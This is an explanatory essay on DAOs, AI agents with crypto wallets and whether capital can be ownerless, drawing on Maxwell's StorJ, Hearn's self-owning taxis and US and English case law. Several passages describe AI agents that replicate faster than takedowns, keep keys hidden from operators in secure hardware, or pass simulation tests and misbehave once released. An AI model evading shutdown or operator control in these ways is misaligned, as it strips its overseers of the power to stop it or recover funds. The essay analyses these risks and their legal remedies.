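# DAOs and AI agents with crypto wallets as capital without an owner

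## Wallets, smart contracts, DAOs and AI agents

A blockchain is a ledger kept in matching copies on many computers. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group whose members keep shared assets in programs on a blockchain and move those assets by voting. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as sending payments as well as write text. Since 2024, developers have given some agents blockchain wallets to pay from. In both cases, the assets move when somebody uses the right secret number or when a program's conditions are met, and neither method requires a person or company to come forward as the owner.

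### Keys and signatures

A wallet on Ethereum, the blockchain on which the best-known DAOs run, starts with a random number of 64 hexadecimal digits. This number is the private key, the secret that authorizes transfers from an address. Software multiplies a fixed point $G$ on an elliptic curve by the private key $k$ to get a public key, $K = kG$. The multiplication takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to get from $K$ back to $k$. The address is the last 20 bytes of the public key's hash (a fixed-length digest), according to the Ethereum project's documentation page *Ethereum accounts*.

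To pay someone, the key holder's software writes a transaction with the amount, the receiving address and a counter that prevents anyone from replaying the payment later. It uses a formula to compute a signature from the transaction and the private key, then publishes the transaction and the signature but not the key. Any computer on the network can work out the public key from the signature, hash it, and compare the result with the sending address. If the two match and the balance is large enough, the transfer can go through.

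That check was designed not to depend on who signed. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper behind the first blockchain, Nakamoto wanted two strangers to be able to pay each other without a bank. Nakamoto complained that banks can reverse payments, so merchants have to be wary of their customers and press them for information.

There is also a technical reason. Buterin (2013), in *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2*, separates data that prove their own validity from data that do not. (Vitalik Buterin wrote it for a Bitcoin magazine before co-founding Ethereum.) A signature proves its own validity because any computer that does the arithmetic gets the same answer. Somebody has to report the temperature in Berlin, and the same is true of a signer's legal name. To check the name, the network would need a witness whom everyone trusts, and it was designed to avoid needing one.

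A valid signature cannot show that the same coins were not already sent to somebody else. The network is needed to prevent this. Its computers agree on a single order of events, and they accept a block of transactions only if every transaction in it is valid and spends nothing twice.

So a thief or a program with a copy of a key passes the same check as the person who generated it. Anyone can create an account and transfer funds without registration or identification, and the transfers are irreversible. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, lists these among the features of cryptocurrency that matter directly for AI. But every transfer is public, so the holder may still be identifiable. Nakamoto warned that once somebody learns who owns one key, links between transactions can reveal others by the same owner.

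A wallet is one or more addresses together with the means of authorizing transfers from them. That can be a single key, but a multisig wallet requires approval from several key holders. For example, a club with five officers can require at least three of them to sign each transfer.

### Programs that hold assets

Ethereum also has addresses with no private key. Each belongs to a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold assets and releases them only under the conditions in its code. *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014) gives an example. A wants to pay B $500 to build a website, and puts the $500 into a contract, which locks it. When B reports that the site is finished and A agrees, the contract pays B. If B quits, B can give up the claim to the money. If B claims to have finished and A disagrees, a judge decides after a seven-day wait. A cannot take the money back in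 the meantime, because no key exists that could sign for it.

This solved a problem that had looked fundamental a year earlier. Larimer (2013), in *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics*, imagined companies that consist of public software and concluded that such a company could not have a wallet of blockchain assets, because anyone can read open-source code and a private key in it would not stay secret. Buterin (2013), in *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, proposed splitting the key among a thousand computers so that any 501 of them could sign together and no single computer ever had the whole key. A contract doesn't need this, because it has no private key. But the problem returns for AI agents, because a large language model runs on ordinary computers outside the blockchain, and somebody or something has to keep its key.

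A smart contract can act only in response to a transaction that reaches it, according to *Ethereum accounts*. A contract that holds a million dollars and has an excellent investment rule will do nothing until somebody with a key sends it a transaction.

DAOs and agents mostly hold tokens, which are units that anyone can issue on a blockchain by publishing a contract that keeps a list of balances. For example, holders of UNI, the token of the DAO behind the Uniswap exchange, can vote in that DAO. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to keep its value equal to that of a currency. The American company Circle issues USDC and tries to keep it at one dollar, so a treasury or an agent can hold it to avoid the price swings of bitcoin or ether (Ethereum's own currency).

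Who controls the assets in a smart contract depends greatly on whether anyone can change the contract after its launch. By default nobody can, because the code at an address is permanent. But developers often want to fix mistakes, and OpenZeppelin's *Upgrading smart contracts*, a guide from a maker of widely used contract software, explains how they can change a contract's code while keeping its address, records and balance. The usual method uses two contracts. The first, called the proxy, has the public address and holds the money, and it contains little except an instruction to run the code at a second address. To upgrade, an administrator replaces the second address with that of a new program, as the Ethereum project's own *Upgrading smart contracts* describes. Users continue to deal with the same proxy, but under different rules.

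Each contract in such a pair is unchangeable, but whoever controls the pointer can change the rules governing the money held there. Chainscore Labs, a blockchain consultancy, warns in its glossary that this is often a privileged administrator. The claim that a contract's rules bind everyone forever therefore needs checking for each contract.

### A payment by a DAO

Suppose a DAO wants to pay a team of programmers 50,000 USDC from its treasury, the pool of assets that its contracts or agents can spend. A member publishes a proposal with an explanation for human readers and, in DAOs that vote on the blockchain, the exact transfer that the contract will carry out. Members debate the proposal in a public forum and then vote. Members who own more tokens can cast more votes, as Fortune's *What is a DAO?* (2022) explains. For example, a holder of 40,000 tokens outvotes a hundred holders of 300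 each.

If the proposal passes, many DAOs impose a waiting period, called a timelock, before carrying it out. Chainscore Labs describes the use of timelocks for upgrades, where the delay gives users time to review the change or leave. DAOs use them for payments for much the same reason. After the delay, somebody sends the contract a transaction that triggers the payment. The contract checks that the vote passed and the delay has ended, then transfers the 50,000 USDC to the programmers' address.

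A DAO's code can make a vote the only way to spend its money or change its rules, so no treasurer has to make the payment. *What are DAOs?*, an introduction from the Ethereum project, describes DAOs in general this way. But some DAOs vote on an ordinary website and rely on the holders of a multisig to carry out the result, and those few people could refuse.

### A payment by an AI agent

An agent's payment is quicker and involves fewer people. Suppose a user asks an agent for a market report, and the best data are behind a paywall. *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes x402, a protocol for this situation that the American exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When the agent requests the data, the server replies with a long-unused web status code, "402 Payment Required", and a machine-readable price.

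The model now has the price in its input and decides whether to pay. To pay, it outputs a text instruction in a set format with an amount and an address. Text alone can't move money, so a separate program, the tool, uses this instruction to build a transaction, which it signs with a private key. The network checks the signature as it would a human's and settles the payment in stablecoins. The agent then repeats its request, and the server sends the data.

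The model that selects a transaction and the tool that signs it can run on different machines controlled by different people, and the model never needs access to the key. The tool may also reject the transaction. Shen and colleagues describe newer kinds of account that, instead of relying on a bare private key, let an agent spend under limited authority that the account's holder can revoke. An agent that "has a wallet" may therefore have anything from a spending allowance on someone else's account to exclusive control of the money.

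### From unmanned companies to agents with wallets

*Bitcoin v0.1 released* (Nakamoto, 2009) announced the first version of the Bitcoin software to a cryptography mailing list in January 2009. By 2013 some enthusiasts had begun to describe Bitcoin as a company. In September of that year Stan Larimer called it an "unmanned company" in which coins are the shares and the miners, whose computers process the transactions, are the employees. He classed it as a "decentralized autonomous corporation", a term Dan Larimer had introduced a week earlier. He urged founders to give up control of their creation quickly, because people remain exposed to courts and coercion and the software supposedly does not. Within days Buterin asked whether code could replace a company's managers but keep its workers, by earning revenue, paying people for tasks and finding hardware to run on.

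The following year Buterin replaced "corporation" with the broader "organization" and tried to define the idea. He wrote that a majority of members banding together to direct the money is how a plain decentralized organization should work, but is a malfunction in a DAO, where the program is supposed to make the decisions and humans do what it cannot. By this test most of today's DAOs are misnamed, because their token holders decide and the contract carries the decision out. Usage has since changed, and *Decentralised autonomous organisation*, an entry in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, reports that the term now refers to organizations deployed as smart contracts on an existing blockchain.

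Ethereum launched in 2015, and in 2016 an investment fund on it called The DAO raised about $150 million, according to IEEE's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*. A hacker soon drained part of the fund, and developers split the Ethereum blockchain to undo the damage, according to Cloudwards' *What Is a DAO in Crypto*. The large treasuries date from 2020, when trading and lending services on Ethereum began giving their users tokens that carried votes.

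AI agents with wallets followed from 2024, and shared standards for them came a little later. One of these standards, ERC-8004, gives agents a public identity on a blockchain. It reached Ethereum in January 2026, and Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations across 16 blockchains by September. A registration shows only that somebody listed an agent, not that the agent holds money. Shen and colleagues also find that the sums passing through these systems remain limited.

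In 2014 Buterin used a separate term, "autonomous agent", for an entity that needs no members and could keep working without any human knowing it existed. His benign example was a cloud-computing business that starts on one rented server, sells its services, and spends the profits on more servers, onto which it copies its own software. He had written in 2013 that, in theory, an economic agent needs only the capacity to think and to maintain capital, provided that it creates sellable value fast enough to cover its costs. He did not expect software to manage this alone, because suppliers disappear, interfaces change and code needs repair, and he saw no solution to those problems except human help.

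That was before language models could write code and search for a new supplier. Allen and colleagues now list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, and they treat which of these threats are realistic as a research question. The question is partly whether an asset that only a key or a program can move still has an owner, and partly whether an AI in charge of such an asset could keep it growing with nobody to collect the proceeds.

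## What it means for capital to have no owner

An asset that only a key or a program can move may or may not have an owner, depending on what "owner" means. A thief who copies a private key can spend the coins, but they still belong to the victim. The person with the legal right to a bicycle or a shop usually also controls it, takes the income from it and can sell it, so few people need to distinguish these. With wallets and smart contracts, one person often doesn't have the legal right, the control, the income and the power to sell all at once.

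### Four questions about an asset

In his 1961 essay "Ownership", the Oxford jurist A. M. Honoré broke full ownership into eleven parts, which he called incidents. An owner has the right to possess a thing, to use it, to manage it (by deciding who else may use it and how), to take the income from it, and to sell, consume or destroy it. The owner is secure against expropriation, can pass the thing on to successors, and holds it with no end date. The owner must not use it to harm others, can lose it to creditors, and regains any lesser right in it, such as a lease, when that right ends.

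Somebody can lack several of these and still be the owner. A landlord, for example, cannot move into a flat during the tenancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) treats a private owner's position as a bundle of rights that varies from case to case. Some jurists would drop the word "ownership" from legal language because it doesn't convey exactly what the owner may do.

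Other theorists resist the bundle, and some of them insist that property is a relation between a person and a thing. Many who keep the bundle regard the right to exclude others as its most important part. Katz and Dagan, who criticize that emphasis, put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for a resource. The two views differ sharply over coins whose key is lost, because everybody is excluded from them, including the person who bought them, but nobody sets an agenda for them. An AI that alone held a key could in practice do both, keeping everyone else out and deciding what to do with the money. It would still have no right to anything, because the law gives rights only to legal persons (human beings and entities, such as companies, that can own property and go to court).

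Honoré's eleven incidents are more than the cases here need. Four questions cover them:

- Who has legal title?
- Who can move the asset?
- Who is entitled to the surplus?
- Who can end the arrangement?

Legal title is a claim that public authorities will back. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jennifer owns a steel factory and decides to close it. If her employees occupy it to keep it running, she can have the police evict them at public expense. Someone who holds crypto coins doesn't need the police to stop strangers from spending them, but if a thief takes the coins, they still belong to the victim only because of legal title.

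The ability to move an asset does not exactly match anything on Honoré's list, which consists of rights and duties. The right to manage comes closest.

The residual claim is the right to the surplus, which is the income left after costs. Suppose a kiosk takes in $1,000 a month and pays $700 for stock, wages and rent. The workers and the landlord are owed fixed sums, and whoever holds the residual claim gets the remaining $300, or bears the loss when costs exceed income.

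Whoever can end an arrangement can also rewrite its purpose. A company's shareholders have this power, even if the company was founded for a social purpose. They can amend its constitution by a special majority and, if they all agree, they can change even its entrenched articles (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A trust, in which trustees hold property for other people or for a purpose, can be more durable. English law normally lets adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all of a trust's property end the trust and take the property, but careful drafting can avoid that rule and make the trust's purposes legally unchangeable.

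From here on, ownerless capital means assets that earn income to which no legal person has an enforceable claim. Property without a legal owner does not qualify if someone has a claim to everything it earns. For example, Swadling reports in *Trusts and Ownership* that no one owns the property in a type of trust under the Czech Civil Code, but a trustee manages that property and beneficiaries can have a right to payments.

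### Six hard cases

The table gives the likeliest answers for six arrangements. Where courts have not settled who has title, it says so.

| Arrangement | Who has legal title | Who can move the asset | Who is entitled to the surplus | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins whose key is lost | Most likely the person who lost the key | Nobody | The same person, but the coins earn nothing | Nobody |
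| A contract nobody can alter | Disputed for the contract itself; depositors may keep a claim to their deposits | Anyone who meets the conditions in the code | Whoever the code pays, which may be nobody | Nobody |
| A DAO treasury | A company or foundation that acts for the DAO, if it has one; otherwise unclear | The voters, or the holders of a multisig | Usually nobody, until a vote pays it out | A large enough vote |
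| A charitable foundation | The foundation | Its board | The foundation, for its stated purposes only | The board, a court or a regulator, depending on the country |
| An AI's wallet, with a copy of the key kept by its creator | Most likely the creator | The AI and the creator | Most likely the creator | The creator |
| An AI's wallet whose key no human holds | Unclear | The AI | Unclear in law, and nobody can collect it | Nobody through the wallet, though whoever runs the computer can stop the AI |

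Lost coins are not capital without an owner, though they fit the popular picture of ownerless wealth. Somebody probably still has title to them, and they produce no income.

Whether anyone owns an unalterable contract is a separate question from whether anyone owns the money inside it. A US appeals court ruled in 2024 that the unchangeable contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides who paid whom, were not property. The money passing through such a program can still belong to someone. The $500 in Buterin's website contract, for example, will go to either the customer or the builder. If the same contract sent its money to a pool that didn't allow withdrawals, no one could ever collect it.

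A DAO treasury looks ownerless to a single member, who usually cannot demand a share of it. But the voters can collectively decide to pay themselves from it if the rules allow it. Like shareholders in a company that has never paid a dividend, they have nothing to collect now but could change that.

Among ordinary institutions, the foundation is the closest to capital without an owner. It can invest for centuries, and neither the board nor the founder may keep the proceeds. It still falls outside the definition, because the foundation is itself a legal person and has the claim to its income. Even if no human being is entitled to the surplus, a creditor can sue the foundation, a tax office can bill it, and a court can replace its board.

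If an AI's creator keeps a copy of the wallet's key, the arrangement differs little from ordinary ownership. The creator could leave the AI alone for a year while the balance grows, then empty the wallet in one transaction.

Keeping the key from every human takes some engineering. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, an article about programs that fund themselves from their earnings, describes a method in which a parent program copies a child program onto a rented server. The child switches the processor into an isolated mode and generates a private key there. The hardware encrypts the key so that it is available only while the machine remains in the same configuration. The hardware also issues a proof that the child alone controlled the processor when it made the key, and the parent checks this proof before sending the first coins. The server's operator sees only encrypted data. Someone who tampered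 with the chip could still get the key, so the protection is not suited to extremely large sums.

The operator can also switch the machine off, but this gives the operator none of the money. Unless the AI has put a copy of the key elsewhere, the key is lost and nobody can spend the coins. The definition refers to an enforceable claim because a court might decide that the creator was entitled to the money all along, but nobody could carry out the judgment.

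### Nobody in charge, nobody entitled

People who call a DAO or an agent ownerless often mean that nobody controls it. Control is separate from entitlement to the income, and either can exist without the other.

Suppose an unalterable contract lets people swap one token for another, charges a 0.3 percent fee, and credits the fees to those who deposited the tokens. On a day with $1 million of trades, it collects $3,000, and a depositor who supplied 2 percent of the pool can withdraw $60 of that. Nobody manages the exchange or can change its rules, but the depositors have a claim to all of its income. Larimer's "unmanned company" was similar, with coins as its shares.

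A foundation's board controls every purchase and sale, but no board member has a right to the gains.

People with a residual claim, meaning a right to whatever is left after costs and debts are paid, have a reason to read the accounts, sue a dishonest manager or sell to somebody who would run the business better. When nobody has such a claim, managers can get rich by raising their own salaries, and friendly suppliers can get rich by overcharging. These payments count as costs, and nobody loses money that was legally theirs.

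"Nobody may withdraw the surplus" is ambiguous for the same reason, since it can mean that nobody has the right to withdraw it or that nobody is able to. The hacker who drained The DAO in 2016 was able to take money that its investors had not meant to give away, while the buyer of lost coins has a right to them but no ability to withdraw them. Capital keeps its whole surplus only if nobody is able to withdraw any of it, whether or not they have the right.

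In the second kind of arrangement, somebody manages the capital and nobody is entitled to it. An AI with its own wallet can be that manager. It can choose investments, hire people and respond to a falling price, while a fixed contract can do these things only by rules somebody wrote in advance. AI-run capital that grows for no one therefore has a manager but no claimant. Software developers began to sketch such arrangements fifteen years ago.

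### StorJ, a program that pays its own rent

According to the Bitcoin Wiki, a forum user called julz first described autonomous programs with bitcoins in 2011. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, worked out an example in the same discussion. *StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011) starts with a file-sharing site. A customer sends it enough bitcoin for at least 24 hours of storage and one download, then uploads the file. The balance falls with each day of storage and each byte transferred. Downloads stop when the balance drops below zero, and if it stays negative too long, the program deletes the file. Anyone may pay to keep a file online.

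In Maxwell's view, a well-built site of this sort would need no maintenance and would always have customers. It could pay its hosting bill from its revenue and use the rest to start a copy of itself with another host. Each copy would set prices according to its own costs, so some would compete better than others.

StorJ was not supposed to be intelligent. It could not find a new host or learn to operate there, because the AI of 2011 was too weak, so it would buy that knowledge from people. When it was ready to reproduce, it would ask for bids. A bidder would offer a script for loading StorJ onto a new host and would put up the whole cost of the new copy, and something extra. Because StorJ could not recognize a bad script, it relied on terms that made cheating unprofitable:

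1. The parent pays only the minimum needed to start the child, then runs a series of tests on it.
2. If the child passes, the parent sends it customers, at first through its own server so that it can watch what the child does. The child pays over a share of its profits.
3. If the child stops paying or customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the funds.
4. Once the child has operated for long enough, the parent repays the bidder with interest, keeps some money for itself, and hands the child control of itself.

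In Maxwell's design, the answers to the four questions therefore change during the child's life. At first an investor is waiting for repayment, and the parent takes a share of the income and can end the arrangement. By the end the investor has been paid a fixed return and, like a bank after the last mortgage payment, has no further claim to what the child earns. The parent has no further claim either.

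Reproduction would also let StorJ improve. A parent could accept new application code for a child and try it in a simulation first. Maxwell saw that this test was weak, because it is very hard to prevent the code from detecting the simulation and behaving well until it gets out. A parent would lose little if one altered child was malicious, so he let the altered copies run but trusted them less with customers than exact clones.

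In the Bitcoin Wiki's account of the same process, a parent program gives its child some coins to start with. A child that breaks even survives. Otherwise, its coins run out and the host deletes its account. This selection can produce profitable programs that nobody designed, but the failures cost money. If a program gives ten children $100 each and nine fail, the survivor has to earn back $1,000 before the group makes a profit.

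Maxwell pointed out that customers and investors have legal rights, which they could use to protect a StorJ from fraud and attack. He also imagined copies that use web forms to order the paperwork for a corporation, then place their assets in it. New copies would get subsidiaries, which their users would later own on paper. StorJ would then have had a legal owner of a sort, but the charter would have left the users little authority.

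A startup later took the name Storj for an encrypted storage network, as Hypepotamus' *Startup Storj Rethinks Object Storage with Their Open Source Network* recounts. But the startup had a human leadership team that pitched the product.

### Cars that own themselves

Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer and former Google engineer, brought the idea to a wider audience at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh on 23 August 2013. Duivestein (2014), in *The Future of Money*, describes the talk as being about machines that have their own bitcoin wallets and make business decisions. Hearn's best-known example was a driverless taxi that owns itself. He called it a thought experiment and was not trying to build it.

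The BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* describes how a self-owning car would work. A passenger's phone announces a trip on an open market that Hearn named Tradenet, and nearby cars submit prices. The passenger picks one by price, record of completed rides and comfort. The car uses its fares to pay for fuel, insurance and repairs. It also hires human programmers to improve its software, runs the new version on half of its pick-ups, and keeps it if the results are better.

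Cars with money left over could pool it and order another car from a factory. The new car would give the cars that ordered it a share of its profits until it had repaid this "birth loan", and after that it would be independent. A car in a city with too few passengers could park and wait, or drive to another city. If neither helped, it would run out of fuel, go bankrupt and could be salvaged.

Hearn's cars differ from StorJ in how they use their earnings. He wanted their programs to earn only "a little bit of profit" for a rainy day. Most of what a shareholder would have received would go to passengers as cheaper rides. Capital without a residual claimant can thus benefit many people, but passing the gains on to them slows its growth. A human-written rule in the car's software determines whether it accumulates wealth or gives it away.

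David Bailey, a car-industry specialist at Aston Business School, doubted that self-owning cars would survive. He told the BBC that large groups make and buy vehicles more cheaply, so their fleets would outcompete cars that owned themselves. Hearn countered that a taxi with no corporation behind it can charge less. But a fleet company can also sell shares to pay for ten thousand cars at once, while a self-owning car can only save or borrow, because selling shares would mean no longer owning itself. Hearn himself thought the industry was heading toward domination by firms such as Google and Uber, and he proposed his idea partly in reaction to that.

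In a later talk, *Fight for the right to be ruled by machines*, Hearn (2015) turned from income to control. He outlined a possible fifty years in which politics gets so bad that some people trust only computers to run cars, planes, mobile networks and legal systems, and want to remove the humans in charge. Even if all of that happened in a country, the profits of every network could still go to shareholders.

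### The argument in five premises

Put together, these sketches and their successors suggest an argument that AI-run capital could sustain itself and grow for no one's benefit. It needs five premises:

1. Assets can be held and spent with no legal person holding title to them.
2. An AI can run those assets for less than they earn.
3. The surplus goes back into the assets, because nobody may withdraw it.
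4. No outsider freezes the assets, takes them or stops the AI.
5. The assets outgrow owned capital for long enough to matter.

An AI that covers its costs and reinvests the rest would be running self-perpetuating capital, meaning capital that pays for its running costs and losses from its own income and needs no new money from outside. If someone can withdraw the surplus, it is an ordinary investment managed by an AI. If an outsider can stop it, the capital lasts only as long as nobody with that power objects. If it never outgrows owned capital, it may remain a small curiosity.

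The premise about legal title matters less than its position at the top of the list suggests. A foundation with an AI manager and a charter requiring it to reinvest everything would have a legal owner, but no human would collect the proceeds. Many countries would not let a charity do that forever. Maxwell's corporation was another way to reach the same result. The lack of a legal owner mainly supports the premise about outsiders, since it leaves no owner whom a court could order to hand over the money.

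In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) makes the most definite claim that an agent can hold assets without a person. Xu argues that an agent can generate a pair of keys when it first runs and start trading at once, with no government approval or sponsor. Yet Xu also says that today's agents cannot own assets, because a human holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys, and that shell companies and trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. The two statements are consistent only if "hold" means being able to spend, since keys let an agent spend assets but don't determine who has legal title to them.

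Maxwell asserted that software could cover its costs, at least in a business as simple as renting out disk space. Buterin expected programs to need human help. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call AI systems that fund and extend their own operation a near-term possibility, and argue that such a system need only be profitable in a narrow field or part of the time. They concede that evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods in realistic conditions is limited. Xu proposes a design in which agents buy computing power with their earnings, but reports no agent that has done so.

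Agents keep their surplus in only some of the designs. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to arrange the money when an agent makes copies of itself. Each copy can have an independent wallet and keep everything it earns, so the developer gets nothing. All copies can share one wallet with the developer, who can stop them from operating or reproducing by withdrawing the funds. In the third arrangement, each copy has a private wallet and pays a kind of tax into a second wallet shared with the developer. If the tax were 20 percent of any balance above $10,000, a copy with $15,000 would pay $1,000.

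The independent wallets are the only arrangement in which nobody may withdraw the surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the other two arrangements to come first, because developers profit from them. They also think some developers will release independent agents as experiments, which they compare to the early days of Bitcoin. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet, is one of their examples of a partial version that already earns money.

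To withstand outside interference, Maxwell's StorJ would have split itself among several hosts and kept backups that activate if the master copy dies. Qu and colleagues write that a family of agents persists if new copies start faster than others can take them down. They maintain that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common such agents are but would not prevent them from existing. This claim is weaker than the premise requires, because copies of a program can survive even if its money is lost. The same paper recommends that the law make it possible to freeze or seize an agent's funds.

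None of these writers claims that ownerless capital would outgrow owned capital. Bailey denied that this would happen with cars, and Hearn expected large firms to win. Qu and colleagues come closest, suggesting that self-funding agents might come to dominate some online freelance markets. Otherwise they argue that even a few such agents could do disproportionate damage, as early computer viruses did, so the agents could be important without holding much capital.

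An ownerless fund can grow faster than an owned one because no owner spends its returns. Capital grows at its rate of return after costs, multiplied by the share of the return that is reinvested. At a return of 6 percent, a fund that reinvests everything turns $1 million into about $4 million in 24 years, while a fund whose owners spend half of the return grows at 3 percent and reaches about $2 million. Owners can also reinvest everything, however, and they can add money from outside. The ownerless fund therefore grows faster only than funds whose owners spend some of the return, and only if its AI invests about as well as their managers do.

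*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a claim about the whole economy that resembles the growth premise. It argues that as AI replaces human labor and thinking, people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover. Institutions now serve human interests partly because they need human workers, customers and citizens. As they need people less, they are under less pressure to serve those interests, and losses of influence in one domain can speed up losses in another until they are effectively irreversible.

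According to that argument, people could lose their say over what the economy produces even if they kept title to every share and building. The argument doesn't depend on wallets that nobody can open or programs that nobody can stop. It is relevant to ownerless capital because both concern how much capital depends on people. A fund with no claimant, no human staff and no need for human customers would have no built-in reason to serve anyone. StorJ and Hearn's taxis would still have had to please customers to avoid bankruptcy.

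## How the law treats property and organizations without a legal person

The argument's first premise is that someone or something can hold and spend assets to which no legal person has title. Cryptographic keys and smart contracts make the spending possible, but judges and legislators decide whether it can be true that no one has title. They had rules for lost jewels, dissolved companies and informal business partners long before smart contracts existed.

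### Code that nobody can own

In 2024 an appeals court ruled that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts are not property. The ruling concerned a program, not a sum of money. The service hides payments by pooling equal deposits. A user sends 100 ether to the pool for deposits of that size, gets a secret withdrawal key, and later uses the key to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. An observer can easily link the two payments if nobody else is using the pool, but linking them is very hard when there are thousands of users. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed the developers' power to change the pool contracts.

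The US Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted Tornado Cash in August 2022 because hackers linked to North Korea had laundered stolen coins through it. Six users sued, including one who had donated to Ukraine's war effort through it because he worried that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. The 1977 sanctions statute lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The users argued, among other things, that a program beyond anyone's control is not property.

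In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) accepted that argument for a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel. The statute doesn't define property, so he looked for the word's ordinary meaning and found that property must be capable of being owned. Ownership requires at least some dominion over a thing, and the right to exclude others is among its most essential parts. Nobody can exclude anyone from the pool contracts. The contracts kept running under the sanctions, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw funds.

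The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which count contracts and services as property. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, and a user of an unchangeable program has no second party to contract with. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, but a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. The pool code is more like a tool than a service, which involves human effort. The pools also earned nothing for their creators. Some holders of the project's token received fees, but these came through a separate contract that people could still change.

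The ruling did not make the coins in the pools ownerless. Depositors still had their withdrawal keys, and the Treasury had offered users licenses to retrieve their funds. Willett remarks that no one can control the ether in the pools, but he says this to explain why a user has nobody to contract with. He never decides who owns the ether. The panel also took no position on whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" or has an "interest" in the contracts.

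The panel's reasoning counts against the idea that the capital in an AI's wallet has no owner. The pool code was not property because nobody could exclude others from it. Whoever holds the only key to a wallet can exclude everyone else, so the coins in it are clearly something a person can own, though which person owns them remains an open question.

The ruling is also narrow. It interprets one word in sanctions law and did not stop prosecutors from pursuing the developers separately. The law firm BCLP doubts that the reasoning would cover the many DAOs that keep some control over the services they run. The panel's link between control and ownership would also be hard to apply elsewhere, since people who lose property still own it but no longer control it.

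### Who gets property that seems to have no owner

English law used to have trouble classifying crypto coins because it divided personal property into things that people can physically possess, such as bicycles, and rights that they can enforce only by suing, such as debts. A bitcoin fits neither category, because it has no physical form and isn't a claim against anyone. English judges had still treated coins as property in several cases, and Parliament removed most of the remaining doubt with the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act, which became law in December 2025. Under the Act, a thing can be the object of property rights even if it fits neither category. The Act doesn't list the digital things that qualify, and it has no rule for deciding who owns them.

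Judges would turn to older rules to decide who has a right to property with no apparent owner. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The boy won because a finder has a better right to the property than anyone except the true owner. If an owner deliberately abandons something, the next person to take possession of it can usually keep it.

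When property has no private owner left, the state often takes it over. If an English company dissolves with property still in its name, the property generally passes to the Crown. American states require banks and other custodians to hand over accounts whose owners have been silent for years, and California extended its law to digital assets in 2025. This works for coins on an exchange, which can transfer them, but not for coins at an address whose only key is inside an AI's server, because there is no custodian to send the demand to.

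Suppose a developer puts $10,000 in an AI's wallet, deletes every other copy of the key and publicly gives up all claim to the money. The $10,000 looks abandoned, and the first person to take control of it might be able to keep it. The AI then earns another $5,000 by selling market reports. It is less clear that the developer could abandon that money before it was earned. A court would probably ask whose tool the AI was. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, lets programs form contracts without human review, and its drafters regarded such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. The developer might therefore own the $5,000 and owe tax on it, despite being unable to spend it.

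The law can usually provide an owner, if only the state, for coins that appear to have none, so the premise that they are capital without an owner is weak as a claim about legal title.

### Partnerships that nobody meant to form

When an organization has no legal person, judges can supply one by finding that its members formed a general partnership. Two neighbors who sell firewood together and split the takings have formed one, even if they never signed anything. California law requires only that two or more people carry on a business for profit as co-owners, whether or not they intend to form a partnership. The partnership can own property, and each partner is normally liable for all of its debts.

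The first important legal test for DAOs involved bZx, a lending and trading service on Ethereum. Its founders ran it through a company, then handed control in 2021 to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued the DAO in 2022 for offering illegal leveraged trades. The agency delivered the court papers through a chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its forum.

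Nobody appeared for the DAO, but outside groups argued that it was a technology and so could not be sued. According to Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued*, the court rejected this because the CFTC had alleged that the DAO consisted of token holders, who were persons. It also rejected the argument that people casting different votes at different times had never agreed to anything. The token holders shared the purpose of governing the DAO through its treasury, which was enough to make them an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued under its own name. In June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment against the DAO, with a penalty of $643,542 and an order to shut down its website. A default judgment is weaker evidence than a contested one because the losing side never presented a case.

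The same service led to a second lawsuit, over a hack. In 2021 a bZx developer fell for a phishing message, which gave a hacker access to private keys. The hacker stole $55 million, according to Blockworks' *DAO Governance Could Change Following This Court Ruling*. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, users who had lost money sued the DAO, its founders, its successor Ooki DAO and several companies. They claimed that the defendants had a duty to keep deposits safe and supervise the developers' security, according to the law firm Proskauer. They also claimed that every defendant was a general partner and therefore liable for the whole loss.

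In March 2023 a federal court in San Diego let much of the case continue, finding it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership of its token holders. As a partner, a holder with one ten-thousandth of the tokens could face a demand for an entire $55 million loss, even though their proportional share would be $5,500. They would then have to recover the rest from the other partners, many of them anonymous.

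The title of Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023) makes the ruling sound more final than it was. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* warns against hasty inferences. Dechert also notes that the court was very critical of a founder's statements that bZx had become a DAO to evade regulators. Judges have a reason to impose liability when a structure appears designed to avoid it.

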